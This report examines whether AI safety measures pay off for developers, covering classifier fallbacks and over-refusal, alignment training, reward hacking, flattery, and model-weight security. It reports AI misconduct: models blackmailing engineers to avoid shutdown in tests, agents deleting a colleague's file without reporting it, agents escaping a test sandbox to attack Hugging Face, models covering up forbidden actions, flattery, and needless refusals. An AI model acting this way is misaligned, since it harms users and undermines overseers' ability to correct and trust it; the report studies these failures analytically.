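Fable 5 was much better at hacking and biology than the models Anthropic had previously sold to the public, so the company gave it a much larger safety margin. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests the earlier system refused, because a session can contain many requests and a weaker answer is better for the user than a refusal.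 Fable 5 users were still probably interrupted far more often.

Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions in this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. At the end of June, the company added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it admitted would flag more harmless coding requests.

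Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the model before and after that change. Its success rate on Mercor's software engineering tasks fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from system monitoring data, where the rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Results on professional services tasks barely changed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on another benchmark, ProgramBench, the older model had to take over 100% of the time.

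It is hard to say how much revenue this cost Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. That is one founder's account, and a routing company benefits when customers spread their work across models. But the loss could easily be large. In the invented example, 5% of sessions account for $100 million of revenue. If frustrated users took a tenth of that elsewhere, the developer would lose $10 million, as much as it spends on computing for the classifiers.

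A safeguard that affects very little traffic can still damage a developer's reputation. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on using it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). Researchers were outraged, and the company apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible.

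Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, Anthropic promised programmers about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this second reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which would reduce interventions even if the classifiers were no more accurate.

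### A cheaper safeguard and a profitable one

In the invented example, the private return on classifiers rose from −$244.6 million to −$11 million. Another tenfold cut in computing would bring it closer to zero but not above it, because a program that only blocks requests earns nothing by running. Cheaper computing can therefore shrink the safety tax, but for classifiers to be a win-win discovery, they would have to earn or save more money elsewhere than they cost.

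Whether the redesign saves money also depends on what the developer was already doing. A developer already committed to running the 2025 classifiers saves about $234 million a year and protects the public better, so the redesign is a win-win. If a developer runs no classifiers, the same system adds a new cost of $11 million. Robbins, the Massachusetts jewelry company, was like the first developer when it bought its water system, but that system also cut its other bills, and classifiers bring no comparable saving.

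Classifiers that detect distillation also protect the developer's business by making its product harder to copy. In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Fable 5's classifiers look for this, which Anthropic presents as a safety measure because the copy may lack safeguards. Anthropic has not put a value on the business benefit. Even if the benefit is large, it comes from the distillation classifier and does not make the biology classifier profitable.

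The larger possible gain is selling a stronger model sooner. Anthropic says that without its very broad biology classifier, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back by "weeks or months" while it developed a better one. Suppose that in the invented example the stronger model adds $100 million a year to profit, and the classifiers cost $20 million a year, including lost business. The classifiers would more than cover their first-year cost if they brought the release forward by more than about ten weeks. Anthropic's estimate is too vague to show whether its delay would have been that long.

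This gain exists only because Anthropic's own policy and, for part of June, the US government prevented the company from releasing the model without safeguards. A developer willing to do so could have launched just as early and kept the $20 million.

### Why the cost fell

Anthropic's written safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, helps explain why the classifiers exist. Sharma and colleagues did their work under this policy, which the company first published in 2023, before any state required such a framework.

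The plan is a poor explanation for the drop in computing. The reason Cunningham and colleagues give is commercial, because the first system's overhead and refusals had limited its use in real products. Much of the saving also came from routine engineering. Running a lightweight classifier first went along with a 5.4-fold cut in computing, but a newer classifier model and more efficient software account for a threefold cut on their own, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

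California's SB 53 came too late to have caused this fall in computing cost. Anthropic tested the final system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the day the law took effect. The company knew the law was coming, but SB 53 does not require developers to report what their safeguards cost.

When a government did intervene directly, the burden on users increased. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a report that its safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone and worked with the government on the stricter cybersecurity classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The later cuts in false alarms came in response to pressure from customers, whose feedback Anthropic cited when it announced the September changes.

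A planning mandate would probably have added little to this. Unlike Acushnet Rubber's hidden solvent costs, a 24% increase in computing is hard for a developer to miss. Developers that have not built such systems can also learn from the published papers.

Lost customers are easier to overlook. When a programmer gives up on a model after a third false alarm, the loss does not appear on any bill, and the team that runs the classifiers may never hear about it. Developers might learn something new if a plan required them to estimate this loss.

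## Alignment training: when a safer model is also a better product

Alignment training changes the model itself, so that it does what its developer and users intend and declines what it should not do. Customers deal with the result in every conversation and often prefer it, whereas a safety classifier is separate from the model and brings in no revenue. This makes alignment training the strongest candidate among AI safety measures for a win-win discovery.

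### How preference training made models easier to sell

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because web pages often list questions together. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company trained one such model, GPT-3, to follow instructions. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

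First, OpenAI paid labelers to write good answers to sample requests and trained the language model to imitate those answers. Next, the labelers ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to give answers with higher scores.

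Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A customer could therefore get better answers from a model that is about a hundredth of the size and much cheaper to run. The labelers also found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate and more faithful to explicit instructions. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

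There was an alignment tax even then. The term goes back to a 2021 paper by Askell and others, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the last stage of training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues that found similar losses. The best remedy they tested was merging models, which in its simplest form means averaging the weights from before and after training.

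Customers evidently cared more about getting a usable answer than about the remaining loss. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. No law required this. Other developers adopted preference training because a model without it was hard to sell.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Newer studies report much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) formally defines this loss, the safety tax, as J(θ₀) − J(θ) if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Here J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards.

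Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 1,000 harmful requests.

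| Model | Safety data | Change in GPQA score | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | −23.2 points | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | −7.1 points | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | −15.2 points | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | −1.0 point | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | −14.6 points | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | −8.1 points | 29.5% → 30.5% |

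The average score of s1.1-32B on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 56.3 after training with SafeChain and to 32.5 after training with DirectRefusal. The underlying model had scored 40.8 before any reasoning training, so ten minutes of DirectRefusal training erased the entire gain from reasoning training. LIMO-32B fared worse with SafeChain than s1.1-32B did, losing eight points without becoming any safer.

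No developer would sell a model damaged this badly, and the experiment is cruder than commercial practice. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last and used only safety examples, although OpenAI had already limited such losses in 2022 by mixing in other text. Some of the tests are also small. One mathematics test has only 30 questions, so s1.1-32B's fall from 40% to 30% after training on SafeChain amounts to three questions.

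Their idea of harm is also very broad. One of their example "harmful" questions asks for a Spanish swear word. A customer learning Spanish would see a refusal as a defect, and it would protect almost nobody else. Part of the measured tax therefore comes from caution that has little external benefit.

Researchers have since looked for ways to lower the tax. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage if it resembles what the model would write anyway. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point when trained on SafeChain, which a related model generated, but among the cases where harmful answers decreased, this one had the smallest decrease. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or train on shorter reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* starts with examples of safe reasoning, then picks training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that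 a program can check. The 2025 survey found that the methods it reviewed helped but left a slight loss.

A developer can accept slightly lower reasoning scores if customers prefer the safer model for other reasons. The formal definition of the alignment tax counts only those scores, so a model can have an alignment tax and still bring in more money.

### Answering safely instead of refusing

Customers notice refusals more than any other part of safety training. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be a worried parent or may be planning to hurt someone. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has to choose one response without being able to tell the two apart.

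OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to train a model by judging its answers, without guessing the user's intent. The model is rewarded for being helpful, but the reward drops if the answer contains something unsafe, and drops further if the danger is severe. Indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of doing the same thing, also raises the reward. The model can tell the parent which bottles to keep apart and what to do after an accident, while leaving out anything that would help someone produce the gas on purpose.

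OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3, which it had trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. GPT-5 is also a newer and stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much the method contributed. OpenAI's controlled experiments also favored the method, so it probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

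*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives, partly because bare refusals proved easy to get around.

Safe completion fits the definition of a win-win discovery well. A refused customer gets nothing for their money, so turning some refusals into useful answers brings the developer a private return without leaving outsiders less protected. The developer gains nothing when a request has no safe part. For example, general advice on laboratory safety would not satisfy a customer who wants to make a pathogen more contagious.

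### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers also train models not to misbehave on their own initiative. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In some, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several companies sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic tried to fix this.

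Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in three tests of misbehavior. Its average rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

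A dataset of three million tokens did as well as the 85 million tokens of direct training. In it, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but never faces one itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the rate was 19%.

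Direct training can also hide a problem without solving it, since it improved the test results but not the broader audit. A developer that reports excellent scores on well-known tests in its safety framework may have trained for those tests.

Anthropic's search for the cause of the misbehavior was somewhat like a factory tracing its solvent. The company found that nearly all the relevant training for Claude 4 had consisted of plain chat, while the tests had the model working as an agent with tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training examples helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The gap was cheap to close once somebody had looked for it. But Anthropic looked without having to be ordered to, and it was using these methods in Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect.

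The cost of such searches is also falling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods greatly reduced the failures with little loss of general ability, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though models suited to this kind of experiment are far smaller than the ones developers sell. The failures were also well characterized, with public tests already available, and the search is harder when nobody has yet described the problem.

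Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was more cautious in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

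This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who themselves found poor generalization when they trained directly on test-like cases. They worked mostly with older and smaller models, and said their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. But Lindsey's caution makes it less safe to assume that a model that behaves well with customers will also behave well in untested situations.

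### Cheating and guessing

Customers have a direct interest in agents that do not cheat. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for finding a shortcut that passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

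OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, for example, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Errors of that size could not account for the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

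Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A second measure from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also counts cheating, using an automated monitor that reads everything an agent did. The report treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

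Cheating costs customers more when they run many agents together, because it can spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that uses teams of agents should therefore be willing to pay more for a model that rarely starts cheating.

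Users already complain about badly behaved agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints from public posts. About a fifth describe harm that was costly to repair or worse. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI program sorted them, but they suggest developers lose goodwill when their agents overreach.

Outsiders also benefit when agents stop cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. In separate incidents that summer, Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)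 attributes the Claude incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models. One of those faults, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, would also annoy a paying customer.

Guessing is a less obvious problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". If a model can't correctly answer 40 of 100 questions, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 responses of "I don't know". A rate of 4% means one or two wrong answers.

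| Model | Share of runs with cheating (Gray Swan) | Share of unknown answers guessed (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% | 11% (Carbon), 4% (Argon) |

The guessing figures come from two Artificial Analysis reports published in fall 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The models did not all run at the same level of effort, so small differences mean little.

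The developers rank in the opposite order in the two columns. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate in the table but the highest guessing rate, while Google does well on guessing. Customers may differ in whether they want a model to guess. A lawyer checking a citation is better off with no answer than with a false one, while someone brainstorming names for a shop loses nothing from a bad guess. Tests that give marks for right answers without deducting any for wrong ones also reward guessing, and developers like to advertise high scores.

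### Flattery

Although an agent that cheats eventually disappoints its user, one that flatters may please them for as long as they use it. When it tells people that their business plan is brilliant or that they were right in a quarrel, it harms them later, or harms the other person in the quarrel.

Preference training can make this worse, because the reward model learns what people like, and people like agreement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt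 the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

The public reaction shows that even the people being flattered can find it excessive. Milder flattery is a harder case. If it keeps users coming back, removing it would do good but lose the developer money. Programmers seem to mind flattery more than most users do, as 9% of the complaints in the collection above concern it. But programmers can run their code and see that the praise was wrong, while someone asking for advice about a marriage has no such check.

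A lack of techniques is probably not the main obstacle, since Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced flattery along with the other failures. A planning duty might have helped OpenAI in April 2025 if it had required the company to list the ways an update could harm users and write a test for each. California's law would not have required this, because it covers only catastrophic harm. The EU's code comes closer, since signatories must consider large-scale manipulation.

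### Overlooked improvements or different priorities

If one developer's agents cheat in under 1% of runs and another's cheat in more than half, the second developer could presumably do much better. It may not realize how much it could improve, in which case a planning mandate could help. Or it may already know and prefer to spend its effort on something else.

The first explanation has some support. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Rates for Google's models range from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. What Anthropic and Google want from their models probably didn't change as much as those figures did, so both companies had probably been missing something they could fix. Kutasov and colleagues' discovery about tools is an example of how that can happen.

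The reversal between cheating and guessing fits the second explanation better. Each of these developers has reached a low rate on only one measure, and can see from its rivals' results that a much lower rate is possible on the other. They have evidently worked on different problems. Price also matters, since customers who choose Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, may accept more mistakes in return.

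A third possibility, between these two, is that a developer knows a rival has solved a problem but not how, because the rival keeps its training methods secret. The developer then faces a search cost, like a factory that has heard of a better degreasing process but has never seen one. Published methods such as Anthropic's lower that cost for everyone, as state engineers did in Massachusetts.

The evidence suggests that models still cheat and guess because developers have other priorities and don't know how to fix these problems, more than because developers have overlooked them. Acushnet Rubber's solvent costs were hard to see, but AI developers test for cheating and guessing all the time, and outside companies now publish the results for free. A plan would add little to what a developer can already read about these rates on Gray Swan's website.

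A planning law therefore causes few of the improvements that customers notice, because companies would make most of them anyway. OpenAI adopted preference training in 2022 and safe completion in August 2025, before any of the three states had passed its law. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for helpfulness and harmlessness before releasing it in January 2025. Even if a California plan had listed these steps, the law would not have caused them.

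R1 also shows the limits of the market's influence on safety. It was a great commercial success, yet Huang and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated prompts got past its safety training every time. Customers had little reason to care, because the people a dangerous answer might harm are mostly not the ones who asked for it.

Customers also can't reward a developer for safety they can't observe. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that current models are mostly well aligned and that future ones are the danger. A model that behaved well in everyday use but badly when it had a chance to escape human control would sell as well as one that was safe in both situations, at least until something went wrong. A developer that spends money on telling the two apart gets little back from its customers, so a legal duty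 to test for the difference could add more here than a similar duty would for cheating or needless refusals.

Gray Swan's next results should help distinguish between the explanations for the gap in cheating. If the developers at the bottom catch up within a release or two, now that everyone can see their scores, they had probably given the problem too little attention. If they don't improve and their sales don't fall, their customers care more about something else, and writing a plan would not change that.

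## Securing model weights: protection that serves the developer too

Customers can't easily tell how well a developer guards its model weights, so good security probably wins it few sales. The developer still has a reason to pay for security, because anyone who copies the weights has its product. Security also protects outsiders, whom a thief could harm by running the model without its safeguards.

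### What a thief gains and the developer loses

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense by stealing the weights. Running the stolen model then requires only enough computing power and the model's design, which the weights may reveal.

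*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, argues that a competitor could sell access to a stolen model at almost no extra cost and eliminate the developer's advantage. That probably overstates the danger to a large developer. Few big companies would knowingly buy a stolen model, and the developer could sue whoever sold it. A stolen model also loses its commercial value quickly. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was promoting Fable 5.1 in September.

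The danger to outsiders lasts longer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip a model of its safeguards and redistribute it widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A thief could keep using such a model for attacks long after OpenAI's customers had moved on to its successor.

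Nobody has a good estimate of how likely theft is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one earlier leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral. The two reports may differ because a person with legitimate access can leak a model without breaking in. National security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-funded state hackers had never become public, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

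### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Examples of what the developer must add |
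|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security tools, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defense |
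| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The measures in the first two levels are mostly good practice for any company with secrets. They also protect customer data and business plans, so a developer has reason to adopt them even if it thinks nobody would try to steal its weights. Many of RAND's experts believed that organizations of all kinds already use many of the lower-level measures.

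Higher security levels interfere more with research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3. Its experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could ease the conflict between security and research, since researchers who can run experiments through a restricted interface have less need for direct access.

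The experts also disagreed about how much protection the extra sacrifice would add. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer deciding whether to pay for SL4 therefore doesn't know how often states will try to steal its weights or how much SL4 would help.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 at detailed requirements, calls for security standards that also keep AI datacenters productive.

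### What developers say they have done

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It describes more than 100 controls, including limits on which programs can run on staff computers and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, but its policy allowed it to apply them early.

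Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because a frontier model's weights are so large. If a model occupies 2,000 gigabytes and a thief can take out only 10 gigabytes an hour without setting off an alarm, copying the model would take more than eight days, which gives the security team time to notice.

These controls are meant to stop roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The list leaves out states that develop new techniques to attack a particular company. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against those states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

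According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though developers would probably end this. A developer that allows weights to be stored this way does not meet even SL2.

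The cost is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the gaps would take substantial investment in equipment, staff and buildings, and that securing the supply of hardware would probably take years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment.

### Distillation takes a different route

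Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, doesn't require access to the weights. Securing the weights does little to stop it, because the developer has to send answers to its customers. The distilled model is usually weaker than the exact copy a thief would get by stealing the weights.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and it switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

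In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says it greatly shortens development and reduces the cost of training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in how that dependence is judged, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China.

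In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Part of the defense was to restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This may also make it harder for any honest customers who relied on the reasoning to check why the model acted as it did. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 30 September post about disrupting a coordinated campaign.

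Anthropic gives both a commercial and a safety reason for these defenses. Distillers can approach its models' abilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and they have released the results without comparable safeguards. The campaigns Anthropic described in February mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which are among the abilities customers pay for most, so the company would have had good reason to stop them even if the copies had been safe.

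Distillation defenses are therefore good evidence that developers will pay for security when a rival threatens their business, but weaker evidence that they will pay to protect the public. Distillation can even benefit customers, because cheaper rival models give them more choice and lower prices. Any public benefit from stopping it comes from keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and has to be weighed against what customers would lose.

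Developers also have to protect their training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A rival that learns a better method can improve its own models, so even perfect weight security would protect only part of a developer's investment.

### Where the private return ends

A developer gains from extra security when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. This is true when d × L > C, where d is the fall in the yearly chance of theft, L is the developer's loss from a theft, and C is the yearly cost of the extra security. If H is the harm a theft does to outsiders, society gains when d × (L + H) > C.

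Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and cause $10 billion of harm to others. The yearly chance of theft is 10% at SL2, 4% at SL3, 1% at SL4 and 0.2% at SL5. Moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $200 million a year. Half of this pays for equipment and security staff. The other half is lost work, because stricter access controls slow down by a tenth 2,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year.

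| Move (yearly figures) | Extra cost | Developer's expected loss avoided | Outsiders' expected harm avoided | Net gain to developer | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | $50 million | $120 million | $600 million | +$70 million | +$670 million |
| SL3 to SL4 | $200 million | $60 million | $300 million | −$140 million | +$160 million |
| SL4 to SL5 | $1 billion | $16 million | $80 million | −$984 million | −$904 million |

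The developer would move to SL3 voluntarily and stop there, although SL4 would be better for society. At these prices, SL5 would be worthwhile for society only if a theft would do more than about $123 billion of harm to outsiders. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might meet that condition, but one that mainly writes good code would not.

The security level at which a developer stops depends on how much it has to lose. In this example, a developer that expected to lose more than about $6.7 billion from a theft would choose SL4 in its own interest, so security should improve somewhat as the business grows. Better AI could also lead developers to improve security, because it could make attackers more capable. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who lack a state's resources. If amateurs can soon do what only criminal syndicates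 can do now, weak security will cost developers more.

The example assumes that every thief costs the developer the same amount, which favors the private case. SL4 and SL5 mainly guard against states, and a state that wants a model for spying or hacking may never sell access to it. The developer might then lose few customers while the public faced a serious new danger. The gap between security's value to the developer and its value to the public is therefore probably widest at the most expensive levels.

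Governments could close the gap by requiring SL4 or by paying for part of it. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. This would make sense if SL5 is a public good that no developer would buy alone, but taxpayers would then be paying to protect a private company's property as well as themselves.

### What a written plan could uncover

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow an approach to securing unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity for the most powerful models. But SB 53 lets the developer decide which attackers to plan for. In the example above, a developer could comply by accurately describing its SL3 security and staying at that level.

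Writing a plan could still reveal cheap improvements below that level. Before Anthropic could limit the flow of data out of its systems, it had to find out where data was going. It called the limits a "forcing function" for this work, and the work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Acushnet Rubber learned something similar when it tracked its solvent.

An inventory of weights could work the same way. RAND warns that a forgotten copy with weaker protection can defeat an otherwise secure system. Suppose a developer lists every copy of a model and everyone who can open one. It finds three copies left over from old experiments, and 400 people with access, of whom only 60 have used it in the past six months. Deleting the copies and removing the other 340 people's access would cost very little and lower the risk of theft for both the developer and the public. That would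 be a win-win discovery, as long as the inventory cost no more than the developer's share of the benefit.

It is less clear that a law would be responsible for such benefits. Anthropic made its discovery by installing a control under its own policy, months before SB 53 took effect, and many of its other controls were already best practice at security-conscious organizations. RAND's checklist is also free to any developer that wants to look for gaps. A mandate would be most likely to help developers that have made no public commitments, if they have never made such an inventory.

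SB 53 is also poorly suited to this because it focuses on what developers publish. A useful inventory would show attackers where to look, so a developer should keep it secret and publish only general commitments. An AI law could let developers keep the inventory on their premises for officials to inspect, as Massachusetts does with factories' plans. Those officials would need enough expertise to notice what was missing, and they would have to protect the inventory's contents.

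## Testing, delay and restricted release: what time costs a developer

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes staff and computing power, but the delay often costs the developer more. It can't sell a new model until testing is finished, and a rival may release a better one first. Acushnet Rubber, by contrast, kept selling seals during the year and a half it spent getting rid of a solvent.

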